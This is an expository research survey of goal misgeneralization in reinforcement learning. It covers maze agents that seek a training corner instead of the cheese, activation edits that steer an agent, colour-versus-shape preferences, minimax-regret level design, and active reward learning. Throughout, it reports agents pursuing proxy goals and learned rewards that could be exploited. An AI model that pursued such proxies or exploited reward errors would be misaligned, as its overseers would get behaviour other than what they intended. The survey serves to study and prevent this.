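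The training mazes don't rule out as much as they seem to. With a 5 × 5 region, an agent that goes to the exact corner and stays there will often miss the cheese. An agent that goes to the top right region and then looks for cheese nearby will always find it. Small movements of the cheese therefore count against the corner as a goal, but not against the region. In CoinRun, the 2% of training levels with a moved coin had it anywhere in the level, which contradicts every rule that confines the coin to one area. The games differ in other ways too, but this would explain why a few large moves helped more than many small ones. (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a version of this maze to test training methods that seek out levels with moved cheese.)

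### Agent or device

Langosco and colleagues wanted a way to check interpretations of behaviour such as "the mouse wants to reach the corner". An agent that bumps into walls at random also misses the cheese, but it isn't pursuing the wrong goal. To distinguish the two cases, they used a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

The method compares two explanations of an observed run $\tau$. Either an "agent" produced it by picking actions that serve some goal, or a "device" produced it by following a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. Some systems fit both descriptions about equally well. A thermostat can be described as a device that switches the heating on below a set temperature, or as an agent that tries to keep the room near that temperature. For other systems, one description is much shorter. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo was a huge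 list of numbers, but "it tries to win at Go" predicts a lot of what it did.

If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the run averaged over all candidate goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability averaged over all candidate devices. Langosco and colleagues computed both in a 20 × 20 gridworld. The candidate goals were every accessible square, plus the actual goal of that episode. Given a goal, the agent takes a best step with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other step with probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. Suppose a run has 20 steps and each was the only best step towards some square. Under that goal, its probability is

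$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{20}\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{21},$$

compared with about one in a trillion for an agent that moves at random. The candidate goals share the prior probability, so the explanation also pays a penalty of up to about 400 for picking out one square, but it pays this only once.

A device in these experiments is a table that gives a move for each kind of square the system may be facing. It can produce behaviour such as following a wall, but it can't explain why the system turns at one point on an open floor and not at another, because the system faces the same kind of square at both points.

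Langosco and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of run. The middle columns show negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Run | Agent | Device | $P(\text{agent} \mid \tau)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the usual goal square, with the goal there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual goal square, with the goal elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
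| Random steps, unless the run meets a memorised route to the goal | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is the mouse that runs to the empty corner. The difference of 15.9 between its two numbers makes the agent explanation about eight million times as probable as the device explanation. The third row is a policy that has lost its skill, and the device explanation is more probable there. The agent explanation is also more probable in the fourth row, so the definition of goal misgeneralization must require a low true reward as well as a run that looks like an agent's. The same calculation then shows which goal square fits the runs best.

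The test was easy because the researchers scripted all four kinds of run and used no trained network. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues also tested the method only in small gridworlds.

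The method is also limited by its list of candidate goals, which includes single squares and the cheese, but not "the top right region, or the cheese if it is close". An agent with that goal would look like a corner-seeker in some mazes and a cheese-seeker in others. Orseau and colleagues allowed for changing goals by giving the agent a probability of $1/(t+1)$ of switching at step $t$, but Langosco and colleagues left this out. Even with switching included, the method would detect that the goal had changed but not why.

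### Channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked for goals inside a network, mostly the one trained with cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called channels. Each number in a grid, called an activation, describes roughly one part of the image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 in total.

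The researchers moved the cheese around in otherwise identical mazes and looked at which activations moved with it. They picked out 11 of the 128 channels by eye. In each, positive activations marked the position of the cheese.

To test whether these 11 channels affect behaviour as well as track the cheese, they also replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, a replacement from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. They measured the effect at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, replacements from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

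The 11% means that the channels carry more than the position of the cheese. A control with 11 other randomly chosen channels supports the main finding. The measure this time was the average change in action probabilities over all squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

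The position of the cheese mattered only for the channels that track it. All of these changes are small, partly because most squares in a maze offer no real choice. Mini and colleagues say the result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels only tracked cheese.

Next they tried to steer the agent by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5 at the point corresponding to a chosen square of the maze. The agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. The edit changed one number in 32,768 and required no retraining.

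To measure how far this control reached, they removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. They scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the route to it. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-step figures, not rates of reaching the target. An agent with a probability of 0.695 at every step would complete a 20-step route without a wrong move less than once in a thousand attempts, although it could recover from mistakes and still arrive.

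The edits worked best for squares near the route to the top right corner and less well further away. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the network must also register cheese outside the 11 channels.

### More than two goals

In the 5,239 test mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The cheese was outside its training region in all of these mazes, so this agent clearly did not ignore it.

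Mini and colleagues asked whether features of the maze could predict if the agent would go to the cheese. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distances were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was less likely to go to the cheese as each distance grew.

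The distance to the corner contributed most to accuracy, which fell to 75.9% without it. Removing either of the other two lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The straight-line distance to the cheese is still interesting, because an agent trying only to reach the cheese as soon as possible would respond only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby prompts the agent to pursue it. They are less confident about the effect of this distance than about that of the number of steps, and in four of the 13 networks it had no effect or the opposite effect.

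The choice of goal thus depends on the maze. At least part of this effect seems to arise after the network has located the cheese, rather than from a failure to see cheese in unfamiliar places. In the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, the channels respond to cheese in several positions, and the agent ignores the marked position when it is moved far from the corner.

A further experiment separated the two attractions. The researchers recorded all the activations at the same layer with the cheese present, subtracted those for the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector:

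$$v_{\text{cheese}} = A(\text{maze with cheese}) - A(\text{maze without cheese}).$$

Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector while the agent was running made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and the agent often behaved as though the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector had no effect. They built a second vector by comparing each maze with a version whose open squares reached further into the top right corner. Adding that one drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. Subtracting the first vector while adding the second produced both effects. This pattern is hard to explain with a single preference on a scale from cheese to corner, because weakening one attraction would then strengthen the other, and reversing an edit would reverse its effect.

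In a correction to their blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers describe the agent's goals as richer than the cheese and the top right. They call it a mistake to have thought that the network had two goals and to have treated runs that fitted neither as exceptions. In some mazes the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the top right. In one of their examples it sets off towards the top right but stops short of the corner, and it reaches the corner only after they add the second vector. That would make sense for an agent whose cheese was usually near the corner in training but rarely in it.

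"Cheese or corner" can therefore be a false choice. The regression has the same weakness because it only separates runs that reach the cheese from runs that don't, so a run that ends in the bottom right counts the same as one that ends in the corner. A test of a moved goal should record where the agent ends up, and ideally include mazes in which neither the cheese nor the corner explains the route.

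It is also unclear whether the fault has a single location. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up on the same network, suggests the fault may come from specific channels that become unreliable in unfamiliar mazes. If so, one could repair those channels instead of retraining the agent.

An agent may develop channels dedicated to one object because it has only one object to find. In Heist, a related maze game, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. In one study, researchers put a trained agent in a T-shaped maze and, at every step, swapped the object at the end of the corridor while recording the average activation of each channel. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels, and the researchers found none reserved for a single object. The levels rose and fell almost in parallel, with average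 correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 in two layers.

When the researchers set the channels' activations for one arm of a maze to zero, the agent avoided that arm, whichever object was in it. The channels seem to mark places worth visiting, so an experimenter who never moved the objects could easily mistake them for object detectors. The Heist network had 5 convolutional layers and the cheese network had 15, so the difference between their channels may be due to network size rather than the number of objects.

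### When position carries no information

Varying the goal's position over the whole maze removes the positional cue, but the agent can still learn to pursue the wrong feature of the goal. Langosco and colleagues showed this in a second maze, where the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random place. In the test, the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem at random places, so the agent had to choose between the familiar shape and the familiar colour. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it.

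Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. They trained 298 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a blue ring, placed at random in 8 × 8 mazes. The 12 possible goals combined three colours with four shapes. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, sometimes with a second, worthless object in the maze. The researchers then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair. The test objects included a new colour and two new shapes.

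Brown and Young first checked whether the agents' choices were coherent. They gave each object a score and used the Bradley-Terry formula to predict choices from the scores. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training did not require this consistency, since an agent trained only to find a red cross never had to rank a green ring above a black diamond.

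Among the 12 agents trained on a single goal with no second object, shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Preferences for early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew, and it barely came to value the new one. An agent that switched from a red diamond to a red cross, and so could go on looking for red, valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained on the red cross from the start. Brown and Young didn't vary how predictable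 the goal's position was, but their result raises the possibility that an agent trained first with the cheese in the corner would keep some attraction to the corner after further training with the cheese elsewhere.

To predict these preferences from the training history alone, they built a small model. Each object is a vector $\phi$ with a 1 for its colour and a 1 for its shape, and its value is $\phi \cdot S w$. The ten numbers in $w$ change during simulated training, and the matrix $S$, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly each feature gains value. If every value starts at zero and training on a goal $g$ runs to completion, the value of another object relative to the goal is

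$$\frac{V(\phi)}{V(g)} = \frac{\phi \cdot S S^{T} g}{g \cdot S S^{T} g}.$$

The matrix $SS^T$ measures similarity. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red diamond 29%, so shape clearly outweighs color. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond and a red cross 42% each. The model correctly predicts a shift toward color in this exception, but it predicts a tie where the real agent strongly preferred red.

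Across all 298 agents, the model picked the preferred object 87.7% of the time. A version that used only the last training goal was right 77.3% of the time, which is further evidence that early goals persist. A version that used every goal but ignored their order reached 87.1%, so the order mattered less than including the earlier goals.

### Colour against shape

The two results don't have to contradict each other, because Langosco and colleagues tested only one colour against one shape, and Brown and Young's own agents differed in whether colour or shape mattered more. Differences in the studies' designs could also have led to the different results.

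Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the second maze and found that shrinking the image for the agent made the red line disappear about half of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. When visible, either object was only one to four pixels, which leaves little shape to recognise. The gem and the original line were also slightly different shades of yellow. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of a preference for colour, since in many runs the agent could not see the red line.

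Poor visibility can't be the whole explanation, however. Ramanauskas and Şimşek made a simpler 5 × 5 maze with clearly visible shapes and pure colours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

The coding of colours offers a better explanation. A network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. It can find a yellow line with the red grid, the green grid or both, and the training reward is the same in each case. If it relies on the green grid, it cannot detect a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem, the only object it can detect. An observer would mistake this for a preference for colour over shape.

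If this account is right, agents that rely on green should choose a green line over the yellow gem more often. Many agents did prefer the green line, but others trained the same way preferred the gem. With black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, and that preference explained 56% of the variation in how they chose between the gem and the red line. Agents trained on a red line against black can detect it only in the red grid, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no ambiguity. But these agents also split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which doesn't fit the account, and the researchers could not explain why.

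| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a maze square | 2 to 3 pixels | about 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training goal | yellow line | yellow, red or white line | 12 combinations of black, red or blue with four shapes |
| Network | 15 convolutional layers | same design | 3 convolutional layers |
| Result | yellow gem over red line, 89% | yellow gem usually over red line, but often not over green line | shape usually stronger than colour |

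Brown and Young avoided mixed colours like yellow. They attribute shape's strong influence to a known tendency of convolutional networks, but the other studies also used convolutional networks, so that tendency alone can't explain the disagreement. Network depth might matter, and so might the particular shapes, since a cross may be easier to recognise than a short diagonal line. Chance could also have affected individual results, because Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new random seed could reverse an agent's preference. Adding yellow goals to Brown and Young's mazes, with several seeds for each, would test the colour-coding explanation without changing the network or the object size.

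## Generating levels that separate the goal from the corner

In the CoinRun and maze studies, researchers guessed which proxy an agent might learn, then moved the coin or the cheese themselves. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked whether a training method could find levels that separate the goal from the proxy without knowing the proxy (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025). Their agents train on the true reward, so the results are about policies, not reward models.

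### When a level distinguishes two goals

Let $R$ be the true goal, $\tilde R$ a proxy goal and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, measured by $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible true return:

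$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta).$$

In their version of the cheese maze, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Reaching the cheese earns 1 and ends the episode, and the discount is 0.999. If the cheese is 20 steps away in the middle of the maze, the best return is $0.999^{19} \approx 0.98$. A mouse that runs to the empty corner and stays there earns 0, so the level is $C$-distinguishing for any $C$ below 0.98. A level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. A level where walls seal off the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy earns 0.

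A distinguishing level doesn't penalise every policy that pursues the proxy. Suppose the cheese blocks the only way to the corner. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, so it can never get to the corner. Every policy then earns 0 under the proxy and counts as optimal for it, whether it takes the cheese or stands still. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore call such levels "possibly" distinguishing.

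The constant $C$ specifies how badly a policy has to do for its reward to count as low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directedness but not low reward.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Regret is the gap between a policy's expected return in a level and the best achievable there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

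In the example above, the mouse in the empty corner has a regret of 0.98. In the sealed level, any policy has a regret of 0.

Standard training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing and all returns between 0 and 1. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. By Theorem 1, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of those policies is optimal for the proxy in deployment, but its true return there is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

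For example, suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing ($\alpha = 0.01$), that training can stop once the average return is within $\varepsilon = 0.02$ of the best policy's, and that the best policy earns 1 in every level. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 1 in non-distinguishing levels and 0 in distinguishing ones. Its training average is 0.99, so training can stop. If 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing, its average there is 0.05.

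The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Whether it happens depends on which of the acceptable policies the learning algorithm tends to find, which the theorem does not model.

Raising $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$ rules out this mouse, but a policy that is perfect on ordinary levels can still lose an average of $\varepsilon/\alpha$ on distinguishing levels. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, that loss is 0.4 at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 0.2 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

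The alternative is to minimise regret on the worst possible mix of levels:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is any probability distribution over the available levels and $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret on it. Theorem 2 states that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any deployment mix. The proof is short. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix, including the one in deployment. The mouse that runs to the corner has a worst-case regret of 1, so the objective rejects it however rare distinguishing levels are in training.

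The same $\varepsilon$ is much harder to achieve for worst-case regret than for average return. An agent whose average return is within 0.02 of the best can fail completely on 2% of levels, while one with a worst-case regret of 0.02 can't fail completely on any. Training also has to find the worst levels. If the search only finds mixes of levels whose regret is within 0.1 of the worst case, the guarantee weakens from 0.02 to 0.12.

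The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything. If a level has cheese behind one of two identical doors, and opening one locks the other, no policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. The objective then doesn't reward reducing a regret of 0.5 in other levels, so a mouse could ignore cheese in plain view half of the time. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed experimentally that learning stagnates in this way, and proposed a stricter objective under which it continues.

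Minimising regret differs from maximising the worst-case return. The lowest returns come from impossible levels, which teach the agent nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels by low return in the cheese maze, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the selected levels for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Selecting levels by high regret avoids impossible levels because regret is 0 when no policy can succeed.

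### Three ways to choose training levels

Domain randomization is the standard way to maximise average return. At each iteration, the program generates a new batch of levels from the fixed training mix, the agent plays them, and PPO updates the policy.

The other two methods belong to unsupervised environment design, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes as generating environments automatically and adapting them to the agent throughout training. A second process, the adversary, chooses levels where the agent's regret is high. *DiscoGen* (2026) lists other quantities an adversary can maximise, including how learnable a level is.

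Prioritized level replay keeps a buffer, in this study 4,096 levels, and alternates between two operations:

1. It generates new levels from the training mix, lets the agent play them without learning, and estimates the agent's regret on each. Levels with high regret enter the buffer and push out levels with low regret.
2. It draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates.

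If 0.1% of generated levels are distinguishing, four batches of 256 levels contain about one. Domain randomization uses that level once and discards it. Level replay can keep using it as long as the agent ignores the cheese, because the regret stays high.

ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels, adds a third operation, editing. After training on levels from the buffer, it makes 12 small random edits to each, estimates the agent's regret on the edited versions and keeps those with high regret. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but could not move the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make more distinguishing levels from those it had already found, but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

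All three methods used the same number of training steps. The regret-based methods also played levels without learning from them, so a run in the cheese maze took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

### Estimating regret

The adversary needs the value of the best possible return in each level, which is easy to calculate only in simple games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimates of this value.

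The max-latest estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level minus its current average return. It requires no knowledge of the game, but it can miss the fault the adversary is meant to find, because it works only if the agent sometimes succeeds by accident. If the agent has never reached the cheese in a level, both returns are 0, so the estimate is 0 even though the true regret may be 0.98.

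The oracle-latest estimate replaces the highest past return with the true maximum return. In the mazes, an algorithm finds the length $d$ of the shortest path to the cheese, and the maximum return is $0.999^{d-1}$. The researchers included this estimate to simulate a better estimator than is currently available for complex tasks.

*SPADE* (2026) estimates regret differently, in a system where a language model designs tasks for a reasoning agent. The model also writes a short hint for each task, and a large gap between the agent's results with and without the hint indicates high regret. The gap is small if the agent has already mastered the task or fails even with the hint. With a good hint, this method could detect a solvable task that the agent has never solved. With smaller models, misleading hints sometimes pushed the estimate below zero.

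### Results in three environments

The experiments used 13 × 13 grids. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column shows the approximate share at which agents trained with domain randomization began to pursue the true goal in distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share needed |
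|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish on one square | cheese and dish apart | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | collect keys as well as chests | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting all the keys is nearly the right strategy when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when they are plentiful.

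Below these shares, agents still did well on ordinary levels and earned high proxy returns on distinguishing ones, so they had learned to play the game but with the wrong goal. The 2% that greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun lies between these figures. The share needed also depends on how prominent the proxy is in the agent's input. In Cheese on a Dish, one layer of the image marks the cheese and six mark the dish. When only one layer marked the dish, domain randomization was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels.

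The regret-based methods generally worked with fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked when these levels made up 1% of the training mix, and some worked with even fewer. ACCEL with the oracle estimate was robust in all three environments at every share above zero. The adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the training mix, except with the max-latest estimate in Keys and Chests. This supports the explanation that the methods helped by giving the agent extra practice on these levels, rather than through some side effect.

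In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually recovered at a share of 0.1% when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization were still less effective than 200 million steps of most of the regret-based methods.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than domain randomization. Chests are rare in distinguishing levels, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance. The estimate therefore understates the agent's regret, and the adversary passes over those levels. ACCEL also did worse than plain level replay, probably because its edits filled the buffer with variants of the wrong levels. With the oracle estimate, ACCEL succeeded in the same environment.

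When no distinguishing levels occurred in training, ACCEL worked only if its edits could create them. One variant ended each series of edits by moving the cheese to a random square, and it filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even at $\alpha = 0$, with either estimate. But a researcher who can write that edit could also have placed the cheese at random from the start, and domain randomization would then have worked too. Such edits can move everything in the level, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which feature is the proxy, but they must still be able to change the goal's position.

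If no level available before deployment distinguishes the goals, neither replay nor editing can help. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

### Mapping performance by cheese position

An average over random test levels doesn't show where the agent fails. The researchers therefore fixed one layout of walls and one starting square, and created 122 levels, each with the cheese on a different open square. They coloured each square by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

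A policy that only seeks the corner would produce a map with high values at the corner and on the squares it crosses on the way. A policy that looks for cheese only near the corner should produce high values throughout the area around the corner. The maps in the study roughly matched the averages, with larger areas of success for the more advanced methods and for higher shares of distinguishing levels. They also showed blind spots, positions where an agent failed even though its training had largely worked.

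The map keeps the walls and start the same, so differences between squares come from the cheese's position, including its distance from the start. But it covers only one layout and one training run per setting, so a blind spot might be specific to that layout or that run.

One could draw the same map for a reward model, without training a policy, by placing the mouse and the cheese together on each square in turn and recording the predicted reward. A second map, with the mouse on each square and the cheese elsewhere, would show whether the model predicts high reward everywhere.

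### When the reward itself is learned

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in levels that separate the goal from the corner, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in these unusual cases. In their experiments, the program has access to the cheese's location, whereas a reward model trained only on mazes with the cheese in the corner can fit its training data without learning to locate the cheese.

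Suppose the learned reward is $R_{\text{corner}}$, which gives 1 for reaching the corner. With the cheese in the centre, a mouse that runs to the corner has no regret under this reward, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing the level. A mouse that goes to the cheese has a regret of nearly 1, and the adversary would keep selecting that level until the mouse stopped going to the cheese. Theorem 2 still holds, but its guarantee applies to $R_{\text{corner}}$. Minimising regret would produce an agent that seeks the corner more reliably than one trained with domain randomization.

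A reward that is only partly wrong could also cause problems. McKinney and colleagues found spurious high rewards in a room that their training data rarely covered. An adversary that searches for levels with a large gap between the best possible return and the agent's return would tend to find such errors, and the agent would learn to exploit them in training.

Searching for distinguishing levels can still be useful with a learned reward, but someone has to supply new information about the goal in the levels the search finds.

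### Choosing environments to learn the reward

In Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that information comes from an expert. The learner picks an environment, watches the expert act there, updates its beliefs about the reward and picks again. With $\mathbb{P}$ as its current beliefs over rewards, it picks the environment $T$ that solves

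$$\max_{T}\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathbb{P}}\big[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big],$$

where $V^{*}_{R,T}$ is the best return under $R$ and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the return of policy $\pi$. In other words, it looks for an environment where no single policy does well under all the rewards it still considers plausible.

Suppose the learner thinks $R_{\text{cheese}}$ and $R_{\text{corner}}$ are equally likely. With the cheese in the corner, one policy is optimal for both, so the expected regret is 0. With the cheese in the centre and too little time to visit both places, every policy has an expected regret of at least 0.5. The learner therefore moves the cheese, which it can do without knowing which reward is right. The expert's route then shows which one is right, provided the expert can be trusted.

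In the experiment, the learner could move walls but not goals. The expert wanted to reach any of three goal squares while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the expert kept going to the nearest goal, in the top right corner, so the learned reward missed the other two. Three mazes with random walls weren't enough to find all the goals, and some of these mazes could not be solved. With three mazes chosen by the formula and two runs in each, the learner found all three goals and the lava strips.

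This reward depends only on the mouse's square, so it can represent three fixed goals but not "wherever the cheese is". Separating the cheese from the corner would require a state that includes the cheese's position and a learner that can change that position.

For continuous tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the beliefs with a set of rewards, each learned from a different environment. They then trained new policies on the final reward in environments the expert had never visited, which tests the reward itself. The scores below run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the expert.

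| Where the expert acted | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| environments chosen by the learner | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

All three rows use 50 expert runs, so variety helped in most cases even without more data. Choosing the environments deliberately helped in the maze and perhaps in Swimmer, but not in the other two tasks.

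Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a mathematical guarantee. They measure how informative an environment can be about each aspect of the reward by how strongly that aspect affects the expert's behaviour there. The learner first cycles through the available environments, then picks whichever is most informative relative to what it has already learned.

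As a simplified example, suppose the learner has 50 units of information about the penalty for hitting walls and 1 unit about whether the reward comes from the cheese or the corner. One maze would add 5 units about walls, a relative gain of 0.1. Another would add 1 unit about cheese versus corner, a relative gain of 1. The learner picks the second maze, although it adds less information in total.

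After the initial cycling, the worst-case loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments there are. A new environment adds a loss for any aspect of the reward that matters there but that none of the available environments reveals. For example, if the cheese is in the corner in all the available environments, demonstrations can't show whether the reward is for reaching the cheese or the corner, and more demonstrations in these environments won't reduce this additional loss.

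In a test with 100 random mazes, actively choosing mazes from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through them did with 100. Villin and colleagues also compared their method with the earlier method of Kleine Buening and colleagues on randomly generated problems. When the training environments differed from one another to varying degrees, the worst-case loss on 1,000 unseen environments was 0.126 for active choice from the start, 0.165 for the earlier method and 0.196 for cycling. Active choice after an initial cycle, which is the version the guarantee covers, had a loss of 0.136.

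The active method often chose mazes in which every goal was out of reach, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had described unsolvable mazes as uninformative. Villin and colleagues assume an expert who moves at random when all reachable squares have the same reward, so the learner can infer equal rewards from random movement. A person in an impossible maze might instead look for a way out or give up, and the learner would then draw the wrong conclusion. Villin and colleagues' theory does cover experts who deviate from the assumed model, with an error that grows with the deviation. But it requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and the experiments used only small environments.

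A person who already knows the reward can choose the environments instead. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, developed an algorithm for such a teacher, which first selects environments that rule out different wrong rewards and then selects feedback within them. They treat each answer as a constraint on the reward's weights. Let $w_1$ be the weight on reaching the cheese and $w_2$ the weight on reaching the corner, with $w_1^2 + w_2^2 \le 1$. If the cheese is in the corner, preferring a clip that reaches it to one that reaches nothing implies

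$$w_1 + w_2 \ge 0.$$

Comparing clips with the cheese in the corner removes half of the possible weights, and repeating the comparison removes no more. With the cheese elsewhere, preferring a clip that reaches the cheese over one that reaches the corner implies $w_1 \ge w_2$, which leaves a quarter of the original weights. The remaining weights may still reward reaching the corner, but never more than reaching the cheese.

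Larian and colleagues also found that the best kind of feedback depends on the number of queries allowed. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward most with five queries, because each one implies that many alternatives are worse. Comparisons did better when queries were unlimited, because they can rank any two runs, including runs an expert would never produce. For the same amount of feedback, their algorithm led to lower regret in new environments than spreading it evenly.

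## Robot-arm rewards learned from preferences

In a maze, an experimenter can list the places where the cheese might be. It is harder to foresee which measurements a robot arm's reward model will use in place of the goal, because the arm moves through continuous space and the model may receive dozens of measurements at every step. Tien and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 with explicit reward models fitted to preference comparisons. They use the term *reward misidentification* for a learned reward that predicts preferences accurately but produces poor behavior when a policy is trained on it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats the same kind of error as a form of causal confusion during reward learning.

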